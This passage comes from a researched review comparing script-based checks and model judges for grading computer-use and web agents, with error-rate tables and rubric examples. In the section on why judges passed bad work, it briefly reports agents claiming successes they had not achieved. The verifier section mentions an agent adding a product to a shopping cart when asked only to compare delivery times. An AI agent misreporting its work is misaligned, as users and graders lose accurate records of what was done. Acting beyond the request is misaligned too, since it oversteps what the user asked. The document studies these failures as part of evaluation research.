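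The researchers then combined three judges, using two models and both prompts, and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the failing verdicts were right. The published rates imply that the judges agreed on about 178 of the 272 attempts and left the other 94 undecided. That could work well if people can review the undecided cases, but a benchmark can't leave a third of its attempts unscored.

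Requiring more votes can also make a single model's judgments stricter. In the phone study, when an attempt passed if at least three of the six methods using GPT-5-mini voted for success, precision was 90.0% and recall was 93.3%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

Training a judge on a narrow set of computer tasks didn't help. One small model in *CUARewardBench* was trained on attempts at 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. Across all the desktop programs, it passed only 20.1% of the successful attempts, while the same model without that training passed 50.4% with the same prompt.

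An analysis of 53 errors by GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt found several causes:

- **Reasoning (19 errors).** The agent correctly changed the decimal separator to a comma. The judge recognised this at first, then talked itself out of it.
- **Reading the screen (16).** The agent crossed out a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge didn't notice.
- **Working out the action (9).** The agent clicked OK in a dialog box, but the judge concluded from the screenshots that it hadn't. Marking each click on the screenshot would prevent many such errors.
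- **Knowledge of the software (8).** The user wanted larger text, but the agent magnified the whole screen. The judge didn't know that Ubuntu has separate settings for the two.

The remaining error was on the GIMP task in which no screenshot showed the file's size. In most of the errors on these short attempts, the judge had the evidence it needed but misread or misjudged it, so access to the computer would have directly fixed few of them.

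## Do written criteria make a model judge more reliable?

Many of the false positives in the phone study came from judges that overlooked a condition or accepted half-finished work. A rubric might prevent some of these errors, because the judge has to find evidence for each requirement before it gives a verdict. But a rubric can contain requirements the user never set, and the judge may then fail good work, as a narrow script does.

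### From an instruction to a verdict

Rosset and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and the company Browserbase, built the Universal Verifier around rubrics and released it in April 2026. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main tests, carries out these steps:

1. Read only the instruction and list the requirements, with a number of points for each. Some are conditional, such as buying non-organic blueberries if there are no organic ones. Then score the list provisionally from the agent's text and actions, without any screenshots.
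2. Rate how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
3. Keep the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
4. Write down what each of those screenshots shows about the criterion.
5. Use this evidence to decide which conditional criteria apply.
6. Compare the rubric's other assumptions with what the screenshots show.
7. Score every criterion again. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot takes precedence.
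8. Look for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate. In one attempt, the user wanted to compare delivery times for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart.
9. Decide whether the task succeeded.

A final step locates and classifies the agent's errors. A recording with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, though many of them ran in parallel.

WebJudge also rates screenshots, but it gives each one a single rating for the whole task. Rating each screenshot by criterion ensures that every requirement gets its own evidence. One task was to find the face wash that a men's magazine ranks best and buy it on Amazon. One screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for both Amazon criteria, and a later one scored 10 for progress towards the purchase.

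The two rounds of scoring help catch invented facts. A judge that sees the screenshots may use them to fill in something the agent had no basis for saying, so a difference between the rounds is a reason to look more closely. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

### Computing the process score

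The second round of scoring produces a process score, which measures how well the agent carried out the parts of the task:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

One user asks what a window seat costs on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi and back, and asks to be told if there are no flights on the requested dates. The table shows the scores for the real attempt and for an invented one in which no direct flights exist and the agent correctly says so.

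| Criterion | Points available | Real attempt | No direct flights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run the right search on AirAsia | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Find out whether direct flights exist | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Report the seat cost, if flights exist | 4 | 1 | Does not apply |
| Process score | | 10/13 = 0.77 | 9/9 = 1.00 |

Counting the last criterion in the invented example would lower the score to 9/13, or 0.69, and penalize the agent for not reporting a price that didn't exist. Rosset and colleagues count a score of 0.8 or more as a process success, so excluding it changes the verdict from failure to success.

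Excluding a criterion is safe only if the judge is right about the condition. If flights existed but both the agent and the judge missed them, the agent would not be graded on the criterion that mattered most to the user.

### How rubrics go wrong

Models that write rubrics often invent requirements. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville and songs by any of its performers. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5/9 and failed. Without those three criteria, it scored 5/6 and passed.

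The improved rubric still requires two things the user didn't ask for, the names of all the performers and three to five songs for each artist searched. This agent earned full marks on both criteria, so they didn't lower its score. But another agent could satisfy the request as written by finding one performer and two songs, and still lose points.

Invented requirements can also be blamed for a rubric's other faults. For a task about a Jakarta hotel and the nearest coffee shop, Rosset and colleagues show a score of 2/8 under an early rubric and 9/9 under an improved one. Removing the two invented criteria, worth four points, would have raised the early score only to 2/4. The early rubric also gave no points for identifying the hotel, while the improved one gave full marks.

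A rubric can deduct points several times for one mistake. One user wanted the net worth of whichever member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys has the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer, and then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. If every later criterion required the right singer, the agent would lose those points too. The Universal Verifier instead judges each action by whether it was reasonable given the agent's earlier conclusions, so the agent loses points only for choosing the wrong singer. The user still gets the wrong answer, so a process score can't replace a verdict on the outcome.

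Rosset and colleagues found that when a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the attempt, it tended to produce lenient criteria that fit what the agent had done. They therefore hide the attempt from the model until the rubric is finished.

Finally, a criterion can test something close to, but different from, what the user wanted. If the user asks how many people work remotely, a carelessly written rubric might also accept the number of remote jobs on offer. This mistake produces false positives, whereas invented requirements mostly produce false negatives.

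Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the gain in kappa during development, though they call the evidence anecdotal. But with identical prompts, the verifier's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 because the model wrote different rubrics each time.

### An agent stopped by a login wall

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a product in a shopping cart. The agent finds the right product, but the shop requires a login that the user hasn't supplied. The outcome is a failure because the cart is empty. The agent still gets a full process score if it clearly reports the obstacle, because it did everything it could.

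A single score would hide one of these facts. A pass would credit the agent for an unfinished task, and a fail would treat it like an agent that chose the wrong product. Two separate scores also show a developer whether to fix the agent or the test environment.

It is hard to decide which obstacles the agent could have overcome. Rosset and colleagues excuse an agent stopped by a login wall, a sold-out product or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated visitors), but they deduct points if it gives up after a single failed attempt. If a shop has a small link for buying as a guest, an agent that stops at the login page is excused only if it looked for such a link.

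The outcome verdict also relies on a convention that an agent succeeds if it stops just before paying and the user hasn't explicitly permitted the purchase. In the face wash task, the user asked the agent to buy the product, but the rubric requires only the steps before payment. Many users would want the agent to check before spending their money, but some would consider the task unfinished.

### What the tests found

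Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts. Outside annotators labelled another 106, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the set of live-website tasks on which WebJudge was first tested. The table compares outcome verdicts with the human labels. It includes WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, each run with its original model and with GPT-5.2.

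| Judge and model | False positive rate, 140 attempts | False negative rate, 140 attempts | Kappa, 140 attempts | False positive rate, 106 attempts | False negative rate, 106 attempts | Kappa, 106 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
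| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.53 | – | – | – |
| Universal Verifier, o4-mini | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.59 | – | – | – |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

With GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed attempt in the first set, but it rejected about a third of the successful attempts in both sets. This may suit someone who is collecting good examples and can discard some. If used to grade a benchmark, it would understate an agent's success rate.

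When failures far outnumber successes, many of a verifier's passes can be wrong even if its false positive rate is low. The published rates imply that the second set contains 17 successes and 89 failures. On average, the verifier passed about 12 of the successes and seven of the failures, so about 62% of its passes were correct. The false negative rate is also uncertain because there are so few successes. Five wrong rejections out of 17 would give a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 53%.

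The first set of 140 attempts has more successes, about 81, but Rosset and colleagues also used it to improve the verifier over 32 experiments. The rate of 0.01 on this set is therefore probably lower than the rate would be on new attempts.

Running the older judges on GPT-5.2 made them much stricter. On the first set, the false positive rate of WebVoyager's judge fell from 0.45 to 0.10, while its false negative rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. WebJudge became so strict that its kappa fell. Changing only the model removed most of the gap in false positive rate between WebVoyager's judge and the Universal Verifier on the first set. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from its model, which is too simple an explanation for false positives.

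The rows that use the same model provide better evidence for the design. With GPT-4o or o4-mini, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than the older judge. But it also differs from the older judges in how it selects screenshots and checks claims, so these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the rubric.

Another experiment kept the rubrics fixed and changed the model that applied them. When GPT-4o used rubrics written by GPT-5.2, its false positive rate was 0.34, barely below the 0.36 it had with its own rubrics. GPT-5.1 used the same GPT-5.2 rubrics and had a false positive rate of 0.12, a false negative rate of 0.14 and a kappa of 0.74. Good criteria didn't make a weak scorer reliable. Using a different scorer avoided many of the wrong rejections but added some wrong passes.

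### Did the verifier correct the annotators or persuade them?

The outside annotators gave first-round labels before seeing the verifier's verdict and second-round labels afterwards. The results above for the 106 attempts use the second-round labels, which the verdict may have influenced.

The next table compares the verifier with both sets of labels. The counts are calculated from the published rates. The second column differs slightly from the earlier results because those are averages of three runs.

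| | First-round labels | Second-round labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts labelled successful | 29 | 17 |
| Of these, passed by the verifier | 11 | 11 |
| False negative rate | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Agreement rose because people relabelled as failures some attempts that they had first called successful and the verifier had rejected. The number of labelled successes that the verifier passed didn't change. The verifier rejected about a third of the true successes if every changed label was a correction, and more than 60% if every change was due to the verifier's influence.

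Individual annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, and all but one of the changes made them agree with the verifier. Some changes were clearly corrections. In one attempt, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps for Brooklyn but never gave it to the user. In another, it listed the services at several UPS locations. No screenshot showed these services, but an annotator accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services.

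These examples come from an annotator's own account, and anyone could check the facts in the recording. But the verdict's influence could also explain why annotators moved towards it almost unanimously. To distinguish real corrections from influence, researchers could show some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict, ask others to look again without seeing any verdict, or ask new reviewers to judge the changed cases.

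The annotators weren't fully independent of the project, because Browserbase managed them and one of the paper's authors works there. The first round reduces this concern because the annotators hadn't seen the verifier's verdicts, but they had seen its criteria, which probably directed their attention to the same requirements. Rosset and colleagues compare the older judges only with the second-round labels, so it is unclear how much of its lead on this set the verifier would keep with the first-round labels.

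People found the process harder to judge than the outcome. In the first round, two annotators agreed on the process for 72.8% of attempts, about seven percentage points below their agreement on the outcome. The verifier's false positive rate on this set was 0.20 for the process and 0.08 for the outcome.

### Should a judge write criteria before seeing the attempt?

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the judge inspect the recording or the computer the agent used before it writes a rubric. They argue that criteria written without this context can assume files or buttons that a program doesn't have. For example, to check that the agent saved a note, the judge needs to know where the program stores notes.

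This brings back the risk that the criteria will fit what the agent did. To limit that risk, every mandatory requirement must follow from the instruction. The folder where the judge finds the note is a place to look for evidence, so an agent that saves the note elsewhere hasn't automatically failed.

When VeriCUA could inspect the computer, its false positive rate was 7.7% on AndroidWorld, 13.9% on OSWorld and 5.4% on a set of scientific programs. A simpler judge that received only the recording had rates of 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8%. VeriCUA also declined to decide on 18–30% of attempts, which the researchers counted as failures. Its lower rates may therefore have come from better access and caution as well as from the criteria.

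Given only recordings, VeriCUA judged 87.2% of the OSReward attempts correctly, compared with 83.7% for the best of three other judges. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the rubric is written, because VeriCUA also searched the recording several times. On the hardest attempts, using a stronger model raised VeriCUA's accuracy by 2.7 points but changed the accuracy of two older judges by less than a point.

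Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) limit the number of criteria written for each task in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*. Their judge picks one of eight general rubrics, for tasks such as creating or deleting something, then adds zero to two criteria specific to the instruction. Each added criterion must be based on an explicit phrase, value or constraint in the instruction. In one example, an agent entered the right number, 50, in the wrong setting of a code editor, and judges that only looked for the number passed the attempt.

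The researchers tested this method with eight models on the 1,409 attempts from the OS-Themis study. Its average accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 85.0% for a judge that read the last ten screenshots and 82.7% for OS-Themis. The paper reports a 3.6-point gain in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, over the average of those two judges. The gain over the better judge was only 1.7 points. The new method also chose different screenshots, so written criteria may explain only part of the difference.

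### Checking the agent's own files against a rubric

A rubric lists what a judge should look for, but the recording may not show it. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (November 2026), Dücker, Kumar and colleagues tested judges on agents that produce spreadsheets, presentations and other files through tools and code. Experts wrote 67 to 128 criteria for each of 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers independently marked each of the 2,464 criteria as met or unmet, and agreed on 92.1% of them. A senior reviewer decided the final labels.

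The researchers' own judge, Gandalf, works on a copy of the agent's files after the agent stops. It can open a spreadsheet, inspect its formulas and run code, but it can't change the agent's work. Of the three other judges, AutoRubric reads only the agent's recording, Archipelago reads text extracted from the changed files, and Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed procedure for finding and reading files.

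| Judge, using Gemini 3 Flash | Wrong verdicts on banking criteria | Wrong verdicts on personal-assistant criteria |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 19.8% |

The second set has 396 criteria from 24 tasks such as sending messages and arranging events. For banking tasks, reading extracted text worked almost as well as opening the files, but it worked much worse when success depended on what the agent had changed in other programs. AutoRubric did surprisingly well on both sets without opening any files, probably because the record of an agent's tool calls contains much more information than a series of screenshots.

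On the banking tasks, the judges differed more clearly in cost than in accuracy. Gandalf cost $9.81 for all 24 tasks and Archipelago cost $46.73, while their F1 scores for finding unmet criteria were 0.864 and 0.852. Gandalf marked more criteria as unmet when given written guidance on banking conventions, but its F1 didn't clearly improve. Giving it the agent's specialised data tools didn't clearly improve its F1 either, perhaps because the files already contained the data.

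Judging criteria in smaller groups raised F1 from 0.858 with 64 criteria per session to 0.880 with 16, but groups of four scored only 0.870 and cost almost three times as much as groups of 16. The judge prompt in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* presents one criterion at a time, with an instruction to ignore all other requirements. That should keep an error on one criterion from affecting others, but the grouping results suggest that complete separation may not be worth the cost.

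These figures describe verdicts on single criteria. With an average of 103 criteria per task, an error rate of 9.2% means about nine wrong verdicts on each task. Some of these errors will cancel out in a total score, but a rule that requires every criterion to be met would rarely be reliable. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a judge that scores desktop tasks from selected screenshots agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items, but on the final verdict for only 95 of 120 tasks (79%).

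### Scoring every step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies criteria to individual steps. It divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals. For each step of an attempt, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. They spent more than 5,000 hours producing 67,264 labels.

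The best judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, read each whole recording and was right about whether a subgoal was ever completed 94.1% of the time. A second person agreed with the annotator 95.6% of the time. The judge did much worse on feasibility, scoring 61.9 out of 100 compared with 91.6 for people, and on progress, scoring 74.7 compared with 94.1. These scores average F1 over the yes and no labels, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

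Whether an agent stopped at a login wall deserves process credit depends on whether the step was feasible. A judge that misses obstacles will penalize agents for failures they couldn't prevent. People marked 15.3% of the judged steps as infeasible, but GPT-5.6-Sol marked only 5.1%. Reasoning widened the gap, since the same model marked 9.7% when it didn't reason before answering.

A small error rate on subgoals also matters more when a task has many subgoals. The benchmark's main score counts tasks in which an agent completed every feasible subgoal, and the average task has 9.2 subgoals. If the judge's errors were independent, it would correctly judge whether every subgoal was completed in only about 57% of tasks of that size. Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, so the real figure should be higher, but high agreement on subgoals doesn't show that the main score is accurate.

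Unlike an end state, step scores show whether an agent failed at the first subgoal or the ninth, and whether it wasted effort. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the task.

Written criteria are less useful when several paths are valid. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks whose goals are fully specified and whose subgoals depend on one another in a fixed order. At each step, the judge may choose only the subgoal from the previous step or the next one on the list, so it can't credit an agent for returning to an earlier subgoal to fix a mistake.

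Even their example tasks allow more freedom than this. One requires a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation with consistent branding. The branding subgoal comes last, after the separate subgoals for the slides. Many people would choose a design template before adding any slides, but the judge's rules don't allow that step to be credited to the branding subgoal. An agent could also create several slides at once with a short program.

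The Universal Verifier's process score is more flexible because it doesn't require a fixed order, but its criteria can still assume a particular route. The AirAsia rubric gives two points for using the airline's booking search. An agent that found the correct seat price on an official fee page could lose those points, even though the user would have the answer. A criterion about the result, such as the correct price or consistent branding on every slide, would accept any route to that result.

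## Which is more accurate on the same attempts, a script or a judge, and can they be combined?

Most of the error rates so far come from studies of only one kind of grader, so differences between the rates may reflect the tasks and agents as much as the graders. It is fairer to run a script and a judge on the same attempts and check both against human judgments.

### Scripts and judges on the same web attempts

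AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks. An expert labeled each attempt as a success or failure. Lù and colleagues set 196 attempts aside for development, then ran the benchmarks' own scripts and 12 judges on the other 1,106. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, read the instruction, the agent's actions and written reasoning, and the accessibility tree of the final page. Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on the same data. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

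| Grader | Good attempts passed (of 295) | Bad attempts passed (of 811) | Precision | Recall | Total mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The benchmarks' scripts | 165 | 32 | 83.8% | 55.9% | 162 |
| GPT-4o judge | 245 | 106 | 69.8% | 83.1% | 156 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 141 | 31 | 82.0% | 47.8% | 185 |

The scripts and the GPT-4o judge made almost the same number of mistakes, but mostly of opposite kinds. The scripts rejected 130 good attempts, and the judge passed 106 bad ones. For example, when a user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, the script rejected the agent's answer because it named Acadia National Park in a full sentence instead of giving only the name.

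On this data, the scripts were better than WebJudge with o4-mini, which passed 24 fewer good attempts and only one fewer bad attempt. Their precision was comparable, as Xue and colleagues say. With GPT-4o, WebJudge had a precision of 73.7%, modestly higher than that of the simpler judge using the same model.

The errors also affected the four agents unevenly. This table shows each agent's success rate on three of the benchmarks, according to the experts, the script and the GPT-4o judge. WorkArena++ is a harder version of WorkArena, with tasks that combine several subtasks. Llama 3.3 can't read images, so it didn't attempt VisualWebArena.

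| Benchmark | Agent's model | Experts | Script | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| WebArena | Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 17.4% | 47.8% |
| VisualWebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
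| VisualWebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 21.7% | 17.4% | 34.8% |
| WorkArena++ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.4% | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| WorkArena++ | GPT-4o | 18.4% | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| WorkArena++ | Qwen2.5-VL | 13.8% | 11.5% | 14.9% |
| WorkArena++ | Llama 3.3 | 9.2% | 3.5% | 5.8% |

Experts rated the GPT-4o agent above the Qwen agent on all three benchmarks. Under the scripts, Qwen scored higher on WebArena and WorkArena++, and the two tied on VisualWebArena. Lù and colleagues treat this disagreement with the experts as a weakness of scripts, but Qwen also scored higher than GPT-4o on WebArena and WorkArena++ under their judge. On WebArena, Qwen's lead was three tasks under the script and two under the judge.

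Adding or subtracting a constant would not correct these scores, because the errors differ between agents. On WebArena, the script understated Claude's success rate by 24 points and Qwen's by 4, while the judge overstated Claude's by 9 points and Qwen's by 19. WebJudge, also using GPT-4o, ranked the four WebArena agents in the same order as the experts did, although it still overstated Qwen's success rate by about 12 points.

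All these figures treat the experts' labels as correct. However, an expert working on the Universal Verifier rejected eight of 30 attempts that these annotators had labelled successful. At that rate, about 79 of the 295 successes would really be failures. If the scripts had rejected all 79, their recall would rise from 56% to about 76%. If the 79 were spread evenly across the 295, the scripts' recall would stay the same, but their precision would fall to about 61% and the GPT-4o judge's to about 51%. Thirty attempts are too few to estimate the rate well, and nobody re-examined the attempts labelled as failures.

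The judges also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models were stricter in the Universal Verifier study, which suggests that a current judge would pass fewer of the 811 failures, though it might also reject more of the successes. How accurate the scripts are now depends on whether someone has repaired the checks and on how current agents phrase their answers.

### Why the judges passed bad work

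Lù and colleagues looked at mistakes by judges based on GPT-4o and described four common causes, without counting how often each occurred. Two involve the agent's own account of what it did:

- **The agent misread the page.** The user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one. The judge had no screenshot and accepted this.
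- **The agent claimed a success it hadn't achieved.** After several failed attempts to filter a list by a unique ID, the agent wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning.
- **The judge missed part of the instruction.** The user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only added it to the cart, but the judge said it had bought the cereal.
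- **The judge misunderstood an action.** The agent found a driving time but then reported the task as infeasible instead of giving the answer. The judge saw the time on the screen and passed the attempt.

The correct verdict in the cereal case depends partly on the standard. Under the Universal Verifier's convention, an agent may stop just before payment, so the pass could be justified, but the statement that a purchase took place could not.

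Another experiment suggests that a judge can rely largely on the agent's account. A judge using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, had a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 78.3% when it saw the final screenshot. Without the screenshot or the accessibility tree, it had a precision of 60.7% and a recall of 73.9%, using only the instruction, the page addresses, and the agent's actions and reasoning. Its precision was slightly lower with both the screenshot and the tree than with the screenshot alone.

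The judges were of little use for finding side effects, which scripts often miss too. The experts found possible side effects in 72 of the 1,106 attempts. The GPT-4o judge flagged 66 of these, but it flagged about 860 attempts in total (a precision of 7.7%). A Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge flagged about 180 attempts, but caught only 25 of the 72.

### Desktop tasks with purpose-built access

*OpenComputer* (May 2026) reports a much clearer advantage for scripts. Its 1,000 tasks cover 33 desktop programs. For each program, an AI agent first writes an average of 17.7 commands that report the program's state. A command may read an open document through the office program's programming interface, or settings from the database where a browser stores them. Each task's script then uses these commands to run an average of 6.9 checks.

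The scripts matched people's overall verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, and the model judge matched them on 95. Both used the same checklist. On single items, the scripts agreed with people 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the judge. The judge could see more than the last screen, because it could use the record of actions to find relevant screenshots and then request more.

Often the screenshots didn't contain enough information. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which can look almost the same. It might format the wrong selection, or change a field in a panel that is partly closed. In a terminal, the decisive line may have scrolled out of view. A script can read the cell, the field or the resulting file directly.

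The choice of tasks also favoured scripts. An AI model proposes tasks without considering what the commands can check, but the benchmark keeps only those that a script can check in full, which excluded 17 tasks that needed visual judgment. In the diagram program Draw.io, for example, a script can find two boxes and an arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow appears to connect them. A judge might have done better than a script on the excluded tasks.

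Repairs account for much of the scripts' lead. Before the repairs, the scripts agreed with people on 85.2% of the 120 tasks, six points more than the judge's 79.2%. The developers had run an agent on 450 separate practice tasks and compared the scripts' verdicts with those of a model that reviewed the attempts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the script was wrong on 76 of them. The system repaired 68 of those 76 scripts automatically, and agreement with people rose to 94.1%.

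So the less accurate judge helped make the script more accurate. A judge that is often wrong can still help find faults in a script, because a person can check which is right when the two disagree. The method can't find a fault when both make the same mistake, such as accepting a document with a missing paragraph.

### Short answers on a controlled website

Scripts and judges can agree almost perfectly when the answers are short. *TimeWarp* has 231 goals on copies of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Typical goals are to find how many sound bars cost less than $150 or what colour an adapter is. Scripts grade 229 of the goals, and a GPT-5.1 judge grades the two that require subjective comparison.

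The test's design also turns some actions into short answers. When an agent places an order, the shop produces a confirmation code that depends on the product and the chosen options. The agent reports this code, and the script can verify the purchase by comparing it with the expected code, without reading the shop's records. If several products satisfy the request, the script can store several acceptable codes.

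The scripts and the GPT-5.1 judge agreed on 99.87% of one agent's attempts, disagreeing only once. But this agent had received the correct answers and detailed plans because it was producing training examples. The judge passed 98.57% of the agent's attempts, so a script that passed everything would have agreed with the judge almost as often. The agreement rate is therefore very weak evidence of how well either grader catches a wrong answer.

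Both graders can also make the same mistake when the stored answer is wrong, because the judge receives that answer along with the question and the agent's answer. In a separate check of 200 randomly chosen attempts, people agreed with the judge 98.5% of the time. This suggests that such short answers are easy to compare, whichever grader does it.

### What predicts which grader will do better?

Breaking down the AgentRewardBench results by benchmark helps to explain why they differ. These counts are also calculated from the published rates, and the judge is the same GPT-4o judge as in the first table.

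| Benchmark | Attempts | Good attempts | Script: good rejected | Script: bad passed | Judge: good rejected | Judge: bad passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 | 32 | 4 | 23 | 17 |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 | 33 | 8 | 11 | 40 |
| WebArena | 310 | 119 | 55 | 17 | 13 | 45 |
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

On WorkArena, which checks stored records, the script made three mistakes and the judge made four. On AssistantBench, where agents answer in their own words, the script made ten mistakes and the judge made three. The script passed only one of the eight correct AssistantBench attempts. That sample is small, but the result fits the earlier evidence on free text.

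Access to records isn't enough to make a script accurate. WorkArena++ runs on the same business software as WorkArena, yet its scripts rejected 32 of the 52 good attempts. Its tasks are longer, which may give the scripts more conditions on which to reject a result that an expert would accept. The judge also did badly, rejecting 23, so longer tasks may be harder to grade by either method.

On VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on pictures, the GPT-4o judge made 51 mistakes and the scripts made 41. That judge read the accessibility tree, but giving it the final screenshot instead lowered its precision on this benchmark from 63.0% to 60.7%. The people who wrote the scripts already knew which picture was correct, whereas the judge had to work it out.

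A script is the better choice when it can read the fact that determines success from the software and its author can describe every acceptable value. A judge is better when valid results vary in wording or form and the recording shows enough to recognise them. Many computer tasks have requirements of both kinds. For example, if the task is to update a budget and email a summary to a colleague, a script can read the budget cells, but the email could be worded in many ways.

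### Letting the judge query the software

A judge with access to the software can collect some of the evidence that a script would use. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. Their 516 attempts include 104 at office tasks from OSWorld. People checked the labels for those 104 by hand because OSWorld's scripts could be wrong. For each attempt, the researchers replayed the agent's actions on a fresh machine to rebuild the final state, which the judge could then inspect with tools.

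The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last column averages the scores for these three kinds of office task, file management, database work and two kinds of web search.

| Judge | Slides | Documents | Spreadsheets | All seven kinds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini, recording only | 45.1 | 48.4 | 64.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, with access | 76.3 | 72.2 | 81.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, recording only | 58.4 | 69.8 | 70.1 | 64.5 |
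| DeepSeek-V3.2, with access | 83.1 | 78.6 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, recording only | 76.1 | 72.1 | 74.3 | 75.1 |

Access to the machine raised both models' averages by about 13 points, and the largest gain was GPT-5-mini's 31 points on slides. Until it could inspect the machine, GPT-5-mini had an F1 below 67 on all three kinds of office task. A judge that passed every attempt would get 67 if half the attempts were successful.

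A stronger model can make up for some missing evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, using only the recording, had a higher average than GPT-5-mini with access. So the paper's claim that judges with access consistently beat the best judges without it holds for DeepSeek but not for GPT-5-mini.

Access raised GPT-5-mini's score least on database tasks, by 1.8 points, which is surprising because a database is easy to query. The recordings of those tasks may already contain the agent's commands and their results as text, which would leave less for the judge to discover, as with AutoRubric.

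More inspection generally helped. DeepSeek's scores rose with more rounds of tool use, especially on slides and documents. More reasoning helped less consistently, as GPT-5-mini averaged 76.0 at its medium reasoning setting but 73.8 at its high setting. Screenshots worked best as evidence for documents, while screenshots combined with the accessibility tree worked best for spreadsheets.

*AJ-Bench* compares judges only with other judges, so it doesn't show whether a judge with access to the environment would be more accurate than a well-made script. Such a judge has to choose the right thing to inspect on every attempt, whereas a script's author makes that choice once and can test it.

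### Two verdicts on one attempt

The simplest way to combine a script and a judge is to run both and apply a rule to their verdicts. AgentRewardBench doesn't report how often its scripts and GPT-4o judge were wrong on the same attempt, so the next table uses their separate error rates and assumes that the errors are independent.

| Rule | Good attempts passed (of 295) | Bad attempts passed (of 811) | Precision | Recall |
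|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass if either grader passes | 273 | 134 | 67% | 93% |
| Pass only if both graders pass | 137 | 4 | 97% | 46% |

Passing every attempt that either the script or the judge passes would recover most of the good work that the scripts rejected, but it would also pass more bad work than either grader alone. A common version of this rule, in which a judge reviews only the attempts that the script failed, has the same effect.

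If a benchmark required both the script and the judge to pass an attempt, it would reject most of the incorrect attempts but also more than half of the correct ones. It would report about half of an agent's true success rate.

It would be better to have people review the attempts on which the two graders disagree. Under the same assumption, that would be about 266 of the 1,106 attempts, or 24%. If people judged those correctly, about 26 mistakes would remain among the other 840, compared with roughly 160 for either grader alone.

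Real errors probably overlap more than this. A plausible but wrong answer that contains the expected phrase could pass both a text check and a judge that trusts the agent. Reviewers would then have fewer disagreements to check, and more mistakes would remain. In the worst case, the judge would also pass all 32 attempts that the scripts wrongly passed, and requiring both to pass would not remove any of these errors.

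### Dividing the criteria between them

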